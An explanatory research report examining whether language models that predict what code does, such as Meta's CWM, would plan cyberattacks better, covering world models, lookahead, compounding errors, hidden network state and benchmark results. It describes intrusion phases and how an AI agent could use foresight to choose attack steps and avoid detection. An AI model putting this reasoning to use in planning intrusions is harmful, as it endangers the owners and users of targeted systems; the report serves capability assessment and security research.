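# Do AI models that can predict what code does plan cyberattacks better?

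## What is being claimed, and what do the words mean?

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict what text comes next by training on very large amounts of text. Much of that text is computer code, so the models can write software as well as letters and summaries. Some researchers have also trained language models on records of programs running, so that the models learn what code does as well as what it looks like. Other language models seem to pick up some of this ability from ordinary training. This ability matters for security because breaking into a computer system involves a lot of guessing about how software will respond.

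The claim is that a language model that can predict what code will do when it runs will plan cyberattacks better. The proposed reason is that it can foresee what each step will lead to, and so make better choices over the whole attack.

The idea that AI models that can predict what code does plan cyberattacks better combines three claims, which researchers can test separately: that models can predict what code does, that this ability improves their choice of the next step, and that it improves their choices over a whole attack. Each claim could be true without the next being true. A model might predict a ten-line function perfectly and still choose its next action badly, because nothing makes it use the prediction before acting. It might also choose each action sensibly while pursuing a target that was never worth attacking.

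Each of these claims also needs different evidence. Measuring prediction requires only some programs and a computer to check the answers. Showing that prediction improves the next step requires an ablation, an experiment that removes or adds one component and keeps the rest fixed. Without one, a model may attack better simply because it is larger. Testing choices over a whole attack requires a longer exercise. Many security tests consist of capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained puzzles solved by finding a hidden string, and these usually leave little to decide about targets or goals. A cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attack and defence, can leave more to decide. Where a person runs the attack and a model only helps, the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better the person does with AI help than without it.

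### Code, models and agents

Malicious code is code written to damage, break into or spy on a computer system. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind report, similarly defines it by its purpose. That purpose often can't be determined from the code alone. A routine that copies every file in a folder may be part of a backup program or a data-theft tool, and a model that writes the routine has no sure way to tell which.

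A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps may or may not include predictions about code, and a model can reason at length about a program and still get its behaviour wrong. Reasoning and predicting what code does are therefore separate abilities, even if the same models tend to have both.

An agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools and reading the results. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the basic loop, in which the agent chooses an action based on its internal state, receives an observation from the environment, updates its state and chooses again. For a language model, the action may be a command or an edit to a file, and the observation is the computer's output.

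The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It complicates every comparison between agents. If one agent gets further into a test network than another, it may have a better model or a scaffold that keeps better notes.

### World models

A world model is a learned predictor of an environment's next state, given its present state and an action. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, separates two functions: building an internal representation of how the world works, and predicting future states to guide decisions. Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, illustrates both with a pedestrian at a busy street. Before stepping off the kerb, people rely on a rough sense of how fast an approaching car is moving and where it will be in a moment, without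 calculating its exact path.

In symbols, a world model estimates p(s′ | s, a), the probability of each possible next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. A planner needs the estimate to depend on a so that it can compare the likely results of different actions. The model can also predict several steps ahead by using each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction.

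The term "world model" became popular after David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber used it in 2018 for neural networks that learned a compressed representation of an environment and simulated the results of actions in it. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) counts at least six kinds of research object that now go by the name, including video generators that nobody has tested as aids to decision-making. In October 2026, Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, still called the concept loosely defined. The sense that matters for attack planning is the older, narrower one, in which the model's prediction depends on the action taken.

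There is a further dispute about whether good predictions are enough to show that a world model exists. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, argue that they are not. Their example is a program that predicts the next board in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a stored table. It never errs, yet it seems unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. They look instead for a simple mapping from the network's internal activity to the state of the world, and they add conditions to rule out cases where the input already contained the answer. (Their definition covers only the representation of the present state. They leave the effects of actions to later work.)

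For code like the code in the test, a security researcher could fairly say that correct predictions are enough, whatever happens inside the model. But Li and colleagues point out that the question is often whether high performance will carry over to new cases, and an intruder deals mostly with new cases, since the software is somebody else's and its configuration was not in any test. A model that has in effect memorised common programs could score well on prediction and be of little use to an intruder.

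### Two meanings of "code world model"

A code world model is a world model whose environment is a running program or computer. The actions are the statements that the computer executes, and the state is the current values of the program's variables and which line comes next. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) gives the example of a function that adds one to its input. If the program calls the function with 3, the model has to predict, line by line, that the input variable holds 3, that the result holds 4, and that the function returns 4 to the part of the program that called it. This line-by-line record is called an execution trace. Researchers make traces by running real programs, and then train the model to predict them.

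Language models ordinarily learn code by reading the text of programs from left to right and top to bottom. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026) notes that this teaches the patterns of the language well but may miss what happens in execution, when the computer jumps into functions, repeats loops and skips branches. For this reason, Meta included execution traces in the training data for CWM, a language model it released in September 2025. This report uses "CWM" only for that model, although the letters also abbreviate the general term "code world model".

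Other researchers instead use "code world model" to mean a program that a language model writes to serve as a simulator. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), an early paper of this kind, covers programs that simulate environments such as games and simple control tasks. As Murphy describes the method, the language model gets a task description and about ten recorded runs, and writes a program that should reproduce those runs. It then extends, improves and repairs the program, while a search procedure decides which version to work on next. Once the program is finished, a separate planning algorithm uses it to try out actions. The practical appeal is speed, because asking a language model to predict every step is slow.

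*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that a written simulator runs deterministically, so people can inspect it and replay it exactly. If its rules are wrong, it will make the same mistake each time. By contrast, a language model that predicts execution directly can make a mistake at any step, and may get the same program right on one attempt and wrong on another.

The literature does not reliably distinguish written simulators from models like Meta's, which predict what code will do. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a large survey, groups Meta's model with the written simulators and presents it as strengthening their approach. In August 2026, *Code World Model* (2026) also gave that name to a system for generating video worlds, though the paper does distinguish written simulators from Meta's kind of model. The claim about cyberattacks concerns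 language models that predict what code will do themselves. If a planner plays a board game well using a written simulator, that is evidence about the simulator and the planner, but it doesn't show whether the language model could have predicted anything unaided.

### The next step and the whole attack

Gabriel and colleagues describe offensive cyber operations as attacks that aim to gain unauthorised access to a system, or to manipulate, disrupt or destroy it. Most intrusions pass through a few general phases. The attacker first learns what systems the target has, who uses them and what might be valuable. The attacker then gains entry, usually to a single machine or account, and extends that access to other machines or to accounts with more authority. Next, the attacker carries out the purpose of the intrusion, such as stealing information, altering it or putting systems out of action. The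 attacker may then leave, or may try to stay unnoticed for months. In real intrusions, attackers return to earlier phases, and concealment matters in every phase.

Tactical foresight means predicting what the next few possible actions will lead to and using those predictions to choose among them. Suppose an intruder controls an office computer and is considering a change that requires a restart. If the intruder predicts that restarting now will interrupt the computer's user, who will then call the IT department, it is better to wait until evening.

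A strategic decision shapes the whole attack by setting its target, goal, route or stopping point. For example, an intruder who has copied a company's customer records can leave with them or stay and try for the payment system. Staying offers more to gain but a growing chance of losing everything. A single prediction about a program isn't enough to decide between the two.

The usual way to turn predictions into choices is lookahead, which means predicting and comparing the results of possible actions before taking any of them. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) applies it to defence. A language-model agent reads the logs of a network under attack, estimates how far the network has recovered, and generates several candidate actions. It uses a world model to predict the consequences of each, then carries out the one with the best predicted outcome. When new alerts arrive,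 it compares them with its predictions and revises its guess about what the attacker is doing. In principle, an attacker could use the same procedure.

The mathematics of lookahead also shows why foresight and strategy should be tested separately. In the standard form that Ding and colleagues give, the planner looks for the sequence of actions with the highest expected total reward over the next τ steps. The reward, r(s, a), is a number for how good it is to take action a in state s. The world model predicts the states, and in most such problems somebody has defined r beforehand. An attacker in effect has to choose r, by deciding what is worth having and how much risk it justifies. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) lists money, chaos, information and the particular aims of an organisation among attackers' strategic objectives. Predicting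 perfectly what code does would not settle which of these to pursue, although it could make some look easier to achieve than others.

### From writing code to carrying out attacks

Chen and colleagues introduced Codex, a model that OpenAI trained on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems on the first attempt, while its general-purpose predecessor, GPT-3, solved none. The researchers also examined how criminals might misuse Codex. They found it poor at producing standalone malware (malicious software), though it could write pieces that somebody could build into a larger malicious system. It was no better at finding security weaknesses than rudimentary tools that scan code for known patterns. They concluded that Codex did "not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development", but they expected stronger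 models to change this.

OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, and the paper describes the results on malicious code in words, without success rates. The paper also reports that, in tests not designed with attacks in mind, Codex had difficulty with descriptions of long chains of operations and with matching operations to the right variables. This weakness is relevant here because predicting execution more or less consists of following a chain of operations and keeping track of the variables.

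The tone had changed by April 2024, when Gabriel and colleagues warned in a report that AI assistants able to write code could make attacks easier for people with little programming skill. They also worried about code that changes each time it runs, which lets it evade antivirus programs that look for known patterns. Chen and colleagues had already suggested that a more capable model might one day make such code easier to produce. The 2024 report's chapter on misuse relies on other people's demonstrations and includes no new experiments, so it is better evidence of what researchers feared than of what the models could do.

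Both worries are about the production of code. The same 2024 chapter also listed coming abilities that could bring new kinds of misuse, including deeper reasoning and planning, the use of outside tools and longer memory. The report as a whole defined advanced assistants as agents that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, and concern has since shifted toward such agents. An agent with tools can do harm without writing anything new. It can use existing programs, provided it picks a suitable one, reads the result correctly and decides sensibly what to do next. Chen and colleagues' misuse tests did not cover any of this, because they examined what Codex wrote without having it act on a system and respond to the results.

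## Why might predicting what code does help in planning an attack?

An attacker usually has to choose an action before finding out what it does. A language model that could predict the result of each available action could compare those results before choosing. The mathematics behind this idea is simple, but it relies on assumptions that often don't hold in real intrusions.

### From prediction to choice

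Every environment has a transition function, P(s′ | s, a), which is the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A world model estimates this function as p(s′ | s, a). For a program with no randomness, P is 1 for one next state and 0 for all others.

Lookahead uses these estimates to score each action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward and V(s′) measures how good it is to be in state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states and weights each by its estimated probability. The planner takes the action with the highest Q. To look further ahead, it calculates V(s′) by scoring the actions available in s′ in the same way. The number of paths to compare grows very fast with each step. With ten actions at each step and two possible results of each action, five steps produce 3.2 million paths.

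Many planners therefore look only a few steps ahead, take the first action, observe the result and plan again. Murphy gives an example of why observing matters. A safe route is worth 20. A risky route leads at random to one of two places, where one move is worth 30 and the other is worth nothing, and the better move is different in each place. A planner that has to choose both moves in advance values the risky route at 15 and takes the safe one, while a planner that can observe where it is before the second move values the risky route at 30. Likewise, an intruder who expects to learn something along the way should value some routes more highly than one who has to commit to a plan at the start.

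If the estimate p gets closer to the true P, the scores get closer to the true ones, and the planner should pick the best action more often. This is the weakest part of the argument. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that researchers train world models to predict the next state accurately in the hope of better decisions, but that more accurate predictions do not always lead to better decisions.

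In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) measured how closely a planner's success tracks the total error of the simulator it uses. Their planner had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid with distractions that had no effect on the task. They added errors to a perfect simulator of this grid, sometimes to the task-relevant variables and sometimes to the distractions. Two simulators had total errors within 1% of each other, yet the planner succeeded 97% of the time with one and 37% with the other. Across 55 simulators, success was weakly correlated with total error (a rank correlation of −0.25) but strongly correlated with error on the task-relevant variables (−0.84).

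The grid is tiny, and the researchers knew in advance which variables mattered, but the same problem can easily arise with real code. A language model might predict every variable in a program correctly except the one that decides whether the program writes to a security log. That mistake would barely lower its average accuracy. A model can also get many details wrong without harming its plan, as long as it still ranks the actions in the right order.

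A planner can also do worse with bad predictions than with none. In one small test in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner that relied on a language model's predictions scored 0.0, while a simple rule that didn't look ahead scored 5.0. But some of the model's replies may have been unreadable rather than wrong.

### When foresight matters most

Suppose an attack consists of five choices in a row, each with two options, only one of which works. One attacker has a predictor that picks the working option 90% of the time, and another guesses.

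If a wrong try ends the attempt, the attacker with the predictor succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and the guesser with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they can try again after a wrong choice, both always succeed, because they can take the other option. The predictor then saves a little time, because the attacker using it needs an average of 1.1 tries per choice, or 5.5 in all, while the guesser needs 7.5.

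Most real situations fall between these. If each wrong try has a 20% chance of ending the attempt and no other downside, the attacker with the predictor succeeds about 90% of the time and the guesser about 59%. So prediction helps most when mistakes have serious consequences, such as crashing a program or alerting someone.

The number of options matters as well. With ten options at each choice and free retries, the guesser needs 27.5 tries on average, while a predictor that is still right 90% of the time needs 7.5. This could be a real advantage where tries are slow or expensive, even if no single mistake does much damage.

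### How errors compound

The same multiplication applies to longer attacks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time, with no second chances, would complete all 32 about 72% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 19%.

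| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 32 steps | Steps at which the chance of success falls below half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 7 |
| 95% | 19% | 14 |
| 99% | 72% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 693 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula. If p is the reliability per step, the chance of success after t steps is pᵗ, which falls to a chosen level s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. The paper concludes that once a model is reliable, a small gain in accuracy greatly lengthens the tasks it can complete. On this reasoning, even a slight improvement in predicting code could matter a lot over a long attack.

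The formula assumes that reliability stays constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Real models don't fit these assumptions, and can do worse or better than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues tested models on a simple task, looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. Models that answered without reasoning became more likely to err when their context contained their own earlier errors. Reasoning models did not have this problem, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. During an attack, an agent can also notice a failure and try again.

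Errors also compound while a planner is looking ahead, before the agent acts. Rahmani found that when Meta's CWM predicted one wrong command in an execution trace, every later state in the trace was wrong. A planner that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of correctly predicting the state ten steps ahead. Acting and observing the result gives it a true state to predict from again, which is a good reason to look only a few steps ahead and check often, as long as no action taken along the way ruins the attack.

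### What a theorem about capable agents shows

A mathematical result seems to support the claim more directly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, even if nobody built one into it.

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in. Every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent always does the same thing in the same circumstances, and it is competent in a precise sense. For any goal made up of at most n subgoals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its maximum failure rate. An observer can then work out each transition probability from the agent's choices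 alone, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

where P is the true probability. For an event that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle 51 subgoals, and about 0.05 if it can handle 201.

The proof offers the agent a choice between two goals involving an action whose result is uncertain. The agent can aim for a particular result to follow at most k times in, say, 100 tries, or more than k times. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal. If the result follows 30% of the time, the agent will switch goals when k is around 30, so an observer can infer the probability from where the switch happens. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents pursuing only immediate results need no such model. The model becomes necessary when goals take several steps, as they do in nearly any intrusion.

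The theorem shows that a competent agent must be able to predict its environment, but not that adding a model of code makes an agent competent. Every good chess player knows how the pieces move, but teaching someone the moves doesn't make them a good player. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to work out good behaviour for any well-defined goal. But this requires a model of the whole environment and a way to plan with it, and a model of code covers only part of an attacker's environment. They also say their proof shows that the agent has a model, but not that it uses the model to plan.

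The assumptions also fit intrusions badly. An attacker who gets locked out may have no way back, so some states cannot be reached from others. Defenders change their systems, so the probabilities do not stay fixed. Even where the theorem applies, the agent need not have learned about rare events, one of which may expose the attacker. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state. That removes two of the less realistic assumptions, but the extended result still requires every state to be reachable from every other.

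### Why not just run the code?

An agent with a computer may not need to predict what a program does, because it can often run the program and see. Running it also avoids the risk of a wrong prediction. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and the same idea can be applied to software. A planner can also use predictions from another source well. In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026), a language model chose correctly in 98% of cases after ordinary software gave it a correct prediction.

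This objection is strong when the attacker has a copy of the target's software. A lot of software is public, and an attacker can install it and experiment for weeks without anyone noticing. But the copy has to resemble the target. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that running other people's code is difficult even in ordinary software work, because somebody has to install the right versions of everything it depends on, and the tests can take hours. An attacker who doesn't know the target's versions and settings can't be sure that the copy will behave the same way.

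Lin and colleagues also measured how much running code helps coding agents fix bugs. They gave agents 200 real bugs, sometimes with free use of the project's tests and sometimes with none. For the two commercial agents, banning the tests lowered the share of bugs fixed by 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fixed 64% with the tests and 63% without them, and took about half as long without them.

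This weakens the objection somewhat, since the agents evidently didn't need to run most of the code they could fix in order to understand it. But they may have recognised familiar kinds of bug rather than predicted the code's execution step by step. Also, a failed repair in this test had no further consequences, whereas a failed step in an intrusion may end the intrusion.

Anything an attacker runs on the target's own machines is an action in the attack, with real effects, rather than an experiment. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), a paper on training models to predict what programs do, suggests that this ability is particularly useful where running the code is expensive or infeasible. Its evidence comes from competition problems that fit in a single file, but the same reasoning would apply to an attacker who has no accurate copy of the target's systems to test on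 and must avoid visible mistakes. For other attackers, the ability to predict what code does is probably a convenience at most.

### The network is mostly hidden

Predicting a network's next state requires knowing its current state, which an intruder mostly doesn't know. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) describes this problem for penetration testers, who simulate attacks to find weaknesses before real attackers do. They discover the network bit by bit and don't know a machine's settings until they examine it.

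Researchers call this partial observation. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) sets out the usual notation, in which the true state s is hidden and the agent receives an observation o with probability O(o | s). The agent then has to plan with a belief, b(s), which gives the probability of each state it might be in. After taking action a and observing o, it updates the belief:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

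In words, the agent predicts where each possible starting state would have led, then gives more weight to the results that fit what it saw. (The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the new values so that they add up to one.)

Suppose a server has one of two configurations, which seem equally likely, and an action works only on the first. An attacker who can predict perfectly what would happen in either case still has only a 50% chance of success, because being good at predicting code doesn't tell them which configuration the server has.

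But predicting what code does can also help the attacker find out which configuration the target has. If a harmless request would produce a certain reply 90% of the time under the first configuration and 30% under the second, then seeing that reply raises the probability of the first from 50% to 75%. Working out those two percentages partly involves predicting what code does, so an attacker who is good at it can learn more from each observation and may need fewer of them.

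Doing this exactly for a whole network is much harder. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that planners of this kind quickly become infeasible as the number of possible states grows. The researchers who first applied them to attacks had to treat each machine as a separate problem. Language-model agents avoid the calculation by reasoning in words about the likely state of the network, which takes much less computation but doesn't guarantee that their beliefs are consistent.

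### Defenders and people

A program normally does the same thing each time it gets the same input in the same state, but a security team may change how it responds. After one suspicious event it may watch more closely, disconnect a machine or change every password, so an action that worked in the morning can fail in the afternoon. The next state of the system then depends on the defender's action as well as the attacker's, and a model of the code alone doesn't predict what the defender will do.

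Designers of programs that play board games face the same difficulty, and they handle it by having the program predict that its opponent will play as it would. Murphy notes that this has produced Go programs of superhuman strength, but that people have found ways to beat such programs. The rules of Go are fully known and both players see the whole board. An intruder knows much less about the defenders, who have different information and aims and may be away from their desks.

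Much of a network's defence is software that raises alarms and blocks connections according to rules. A model that predicts code well might foresee these responses if it knew the rules, but defenders have good reason to keep them private. IT staff also defend the network, and a language model may have learned something about how they behave from ordinary text. Any help this gives in planning an attack doesn't come from the model's ability to predict code.

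Attackers and defenders can both draw on the same improvements in AI, as *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) points out in arguing for test networks where AI defenders respond to the attacker and adapt. An attacker who gets better at predicting what code does could therefore gain little advantage over a defender who has improved as much.

### Knowledge, persistence and computing power

Even when an agent carries out a long attack, foresight may not be the reason. The agent may have known from its training data which action usually works, or it may have tried one thing after another until something did. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt on its simulated networks, which had no active defenders, and found that results would probably still improve with more tokens. Mistakes do little harm in those conditions, and the five-choice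 example suggests that a persistent guesser can do nearly as well as an agent with foresight.

The benefit of extra computing power doesn't show whether prediction helps an agent plan, because the agent can spend tokens on comparing possible actions as well as on repeated attempts. Predictions that an agent writes out before it acts are also weak evidence. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) found that such predictions mostly repeated what the model already knew, and *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that agents with access to a separate world model often hesitated or misread its output.

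Harsher penalties for mistakes would help to distinguish persistence from foresight. If a single failed action ended the attempt, an agent that relied on retries would lose most of its successes, while one that foresaw results would lose far fewer. Prior knowledge is harder to rule out, because an agent that remembers the right action also gets it right the first time. Ruling it out would require software that is new to the model, so that the model could not have learned beforehand which actions work.

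## How well can language models predict what code will do?

The best language models predict the output of short programs almost perfectly. They do worse on longer runs, and even worse when asked for a program's values partway through a run. They failed almost completely on code from a real software library in the one recent test that included it.

Much of the evidence comes from CruxEval, a benchmark of 800 Python functions between 3 and 13 lines long. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that CruxEval's makers kept only functions that an undergraduate-level programmer could work through mentally. In output prediction, the model gets a function and an input and has to give the exact result. In a second task, it gets a function and a result and has to give an input that would produce that result.

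### How Meta trained CWM

Meta's CWM has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. According to *CWM* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, Meta first trained it on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then on 5 trillion more, 30% of which came from data about what code does when it runs. Further training taught the model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

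Part of the special data consisted of execution traces. Meta's researchers traced more than 120 million Python functions, which they collected from online sources and ran on generated inputs. They also traced solutions to programming-contest problems and the automated tests of real software projects. The researchers then had another language model rewrite about 75 million traces as ordinary prose, hoping that CWM would draw on them when reasoning in words.

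The rest came from an agent working in software environments, where it tried to fix bugs by creating, reading and editing files and running commands. Some bugs were real, and the researchers had planted others. Meta gathered 3 million trajectories, or records of what the agent did and how the computer responded. It kept the failed attempts because a command that fixes nothing still shows how a computer behaves. CWM learned to predict the computer's responses as well as the agent's actions.

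The agent's trajectories look more like an intrusion than the function traces do, because the traces record only a function's local variables. An intruder usually cares about effects outside the function, such as whether a program changes a file, contacts another machine or adds an entry to a log. A model could score perfectly on CruxEval without being able to predict any of these effects.

### A trace, line by line

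One example in the *CWM* paper is a function that takes two numbers, a and b. It copies a into a new variable, y. It then goes round a loop b times, counting the rounds with i (starting from 0), and each time adds y × i to y. With a = 1 and b = 3, the run goes like this:

| State | Action (the line that runs) | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 3 | copy a into y | y = 1 |
| y = 1 | start the loop | y = 1, i = 0 |
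| y = 1, i = 0 | add y × i to y | y = 1, i = 0 |
| y = 1, i = 0 | go round again | y = 1, i = 1 |
| y = 1, i = 1 | add y × i to y | y = 2, i = 1 |
| y = 2, i = 1 | go round again | y = 2, i = 2 |
| y = 2, i = 2 | add y × i to y | y = 6, i = 2 |
| y = 6, i = 2 | leave the loop | y = 6, i = 2 |
| y = 6, i = 2 | return y | the function returns 6 |

The table omits a and b after the first line because they never change, and CWM's format abbreviates unchanged values similarly.

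Given a program's text and a starting point, CWM has to predict both the actions (which line runs next) and the states (what that line does to the variables). In code without loops or branches, the next line is the one below. Elsewhere it depends on the variables' values, so one wrong value can make CWM predict the wrong lines for the rest of the trace.

CWM predicts most individual steps correctly. On CruxEval, an average of 96.9% of the states and 96.5% of the actions in its predicted traces exactly matched the real run, and 88.0% of its final outputs were correct.

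### Why the published scores differ

Meta reports that CWM predicts 94.3% of CruxEval's outputs correctly, while Rahmani measured 85.0%. Most of the difference comes from how they prompted the model. Meta's figure is for CWM reasoning in ordinary language before answering, which took an average of 1,164 tokens. When Meta had it write a full trace instead, it scored 87.7% and used 497 tokens. When it had to give the return value without a trace, it scored 58.1%.

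Rahmani used full traces, so 87.7% is the figure to compare with 85.0%. The remaining gap is small and could come from differences in the prompt or from Rahmani's limit of 8,000 tokens, which cut off 0.8% of the traces. Rahmani also tested CWM on 723 cases from HumanEval, the problem set OpenAI had used to test Codex. CWM had to predict the output of finished programs rather than write them, and it got 91.4% right.

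CWM does better by reasoning in words than by writing the traces it was built to write, which is a little surprising. Before the final stage of its training, reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics problems, it did better with traces (87.3%) than with reasoning (83.3%). The final stage raised the reasoning score by 11 points and the trace score by less than half a point. So CWM's best result is due in large part to general training in reasoning, which other companies' models also get.

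Another of Meta's tests supports this. The researchers asked models whether each of 230 small programs would ever finish running. With reasoning, CWM was right about 94% of the time, and so was Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### Where CWM goes wrong

Some traces are too long to finish. On HumanEval, 4.1% of CWM's traces ran out of tokens before the program finished, almost as many as the 4.5% that ended in a wrong answer. This typically happened with long loops and with functions that process text one character at a time. On CruxEval, each step (a state and an action) takes about 23 tokens, so 8,000 tokens cover roughly 350 steps, and the longest text that CWM can handle, about 131,000 tokens, would cover fewer than 6,000. Ordinary software can run millions of lines in a second, so a trace of this kind can follow only a small piece of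 a program.

Strings, which are pieces of text inside a program, make up 46% of the correct outputs on CruxEval but account for 73% of CWM's mistakes. Rahmani took 15 string functions that CWM handled well one at a time, with an average accuracy of 95.3%, and nested them so that each worked on the result of the one before. CWM got 75% right with two functions, 58% with three, 39% with four and 25% with five. These scores are much lower than its accuracy on single functions would suggest. If each function had an independent 4.7% risk of error, CWM would have got about 91% right with two and 79% with five.

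Rahmani's explanation is that language models process text as tokens rather than letters. The characters "-." form a single token when they stand alone, but inside "a-.-.b" they are in different tokens, so a model may not recognise them. This is plausible, and the same problem would affect other language models, since most process text this way.

CWM made no mistakes with other types of data, such as numbers, lists and sets, even with five nested functions. But Rahmani ran only ten tests for each type, and the functions were very easy, such as doubling a number or adding a zero to the end of a list. The string functions included putting a separator between all the letters and alternating capital and lowercase letters. CWM may therefore have done worse on strings partly because the tasks were harder. Either way, its weakness with strings matters for attack planning, because file names, web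 addresses, commands and log entries are all strings.

### Predicting the result and predicting the next line

One of Rahmani's tests used programs that only shuffle values among five variables. Each line reassigns all five at once, and the model had to give the final values after 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 shuffles. CWM's accuracy fell as the programs got longer and collapsed beyond 64 shuffles. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had to give only the final values, also got less accurate as the programs got longer.

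CWM's errors usually began when it wrote the wrong next line, a shuffle that the program did not contain at that point. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step, CWM only had to predict the resulting values. It then got 90% of the final states right after 128 shuffles, or about 99.9% accuracy per step.

CWM is therefore much better at predicting what a given line will do than at tracking which line comes next. This partly suits lookahead, because a planner comparing possible actions supplies each action and needs the model to predict only the result. However, a single command can run thousands of lines inside a program, and the model would have to get their order right without help.

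The test also doesn't measure how well CWM chooses actions, because each "action" was a line of a program it had been given, and it only had to copy the right one. An attacker has no such program to copy from.

### How the leading models do

CruxEval is now too easy for leading models. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, April 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both got about 99% of outputs right. On ten new inputs for each of 684 CruxEval programs, Gemini stayed at 99.4%, but GPT-5.2 fell to 79.6%. GPT-5.2 got every output right for only 56% of the programs, compared with 97% for Gemini. Giving the variables unrelated names, or rewriting the code without changing what it did, also cut GPT-5.2's score to about 76%, while Gemini's stayed above 95%.

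GPT-5.2's 99% on the original inputs seems to depend on the benchmark's exact wording, perhaps because the model had seen the questions in training. When Spiess and colleagues used a longer prompt that mentioned data types and errors, its score on those inputs fell to 76%, about the same as on the new ones. Its lower score on the new inputs may therefore not show that it understands code badly. The researchers also left the models on their default settings, which may allow different amounts of reasoning, so the contrast between the two companies' models may not mean much.

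The same study looked at inputs that make a program stop with an error. With the benchmark's usual prompt, which doesn't mention errors, GPT-5.2 predicted the right error 15% of the time and Gemini 49%. With an added instruction to consider errors, these rates rose to 81% and 98%. Both models could predict most of these errors, but without that instruction they tended to assume that the program would finish normally. An attack planner that used a model without prompting it to consider errors would miss many of them.

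*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) has the newest results. It built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to hard programming-contest problems. Each case has four questions. Two ask for the program's final output, once with an input that leads to a short run and once with one that leads to a longer run. The other two ask for the values of certain variables during the longer run, first in the middle of a loop and then just after it. The models could not run code or use any other tools.

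| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

The first four models are fairly close together on short runs. They differ much more on the variables' values, which GPT-5.6 Sol gets right about four times as often as Qwen3.8-27B. A benchmark of short programs would show little of this difference.

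The length of the run probably explains some of the errors. In 2,397 comparisons on Python programs, where only the input differed, switching to the longer run turned 528 right answers into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into right ones. But the researchers don't attribute the errors to length alone, because a new input can also send the program down different branches or produce a longer answer, and the questions about variables require several values at once in a fixed format.

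A model can also get the final output right without working through each step of the program. One of the programs runs its loop 1,002 times, but a model that recognises the problem may know a formula for the answer. This would help explain why the models did better on final outputs than on the values along the way. Such shortcuts are enough when only the output matters, but they are less useful to someone who needs to know what a program will have changed if it stops halfway.

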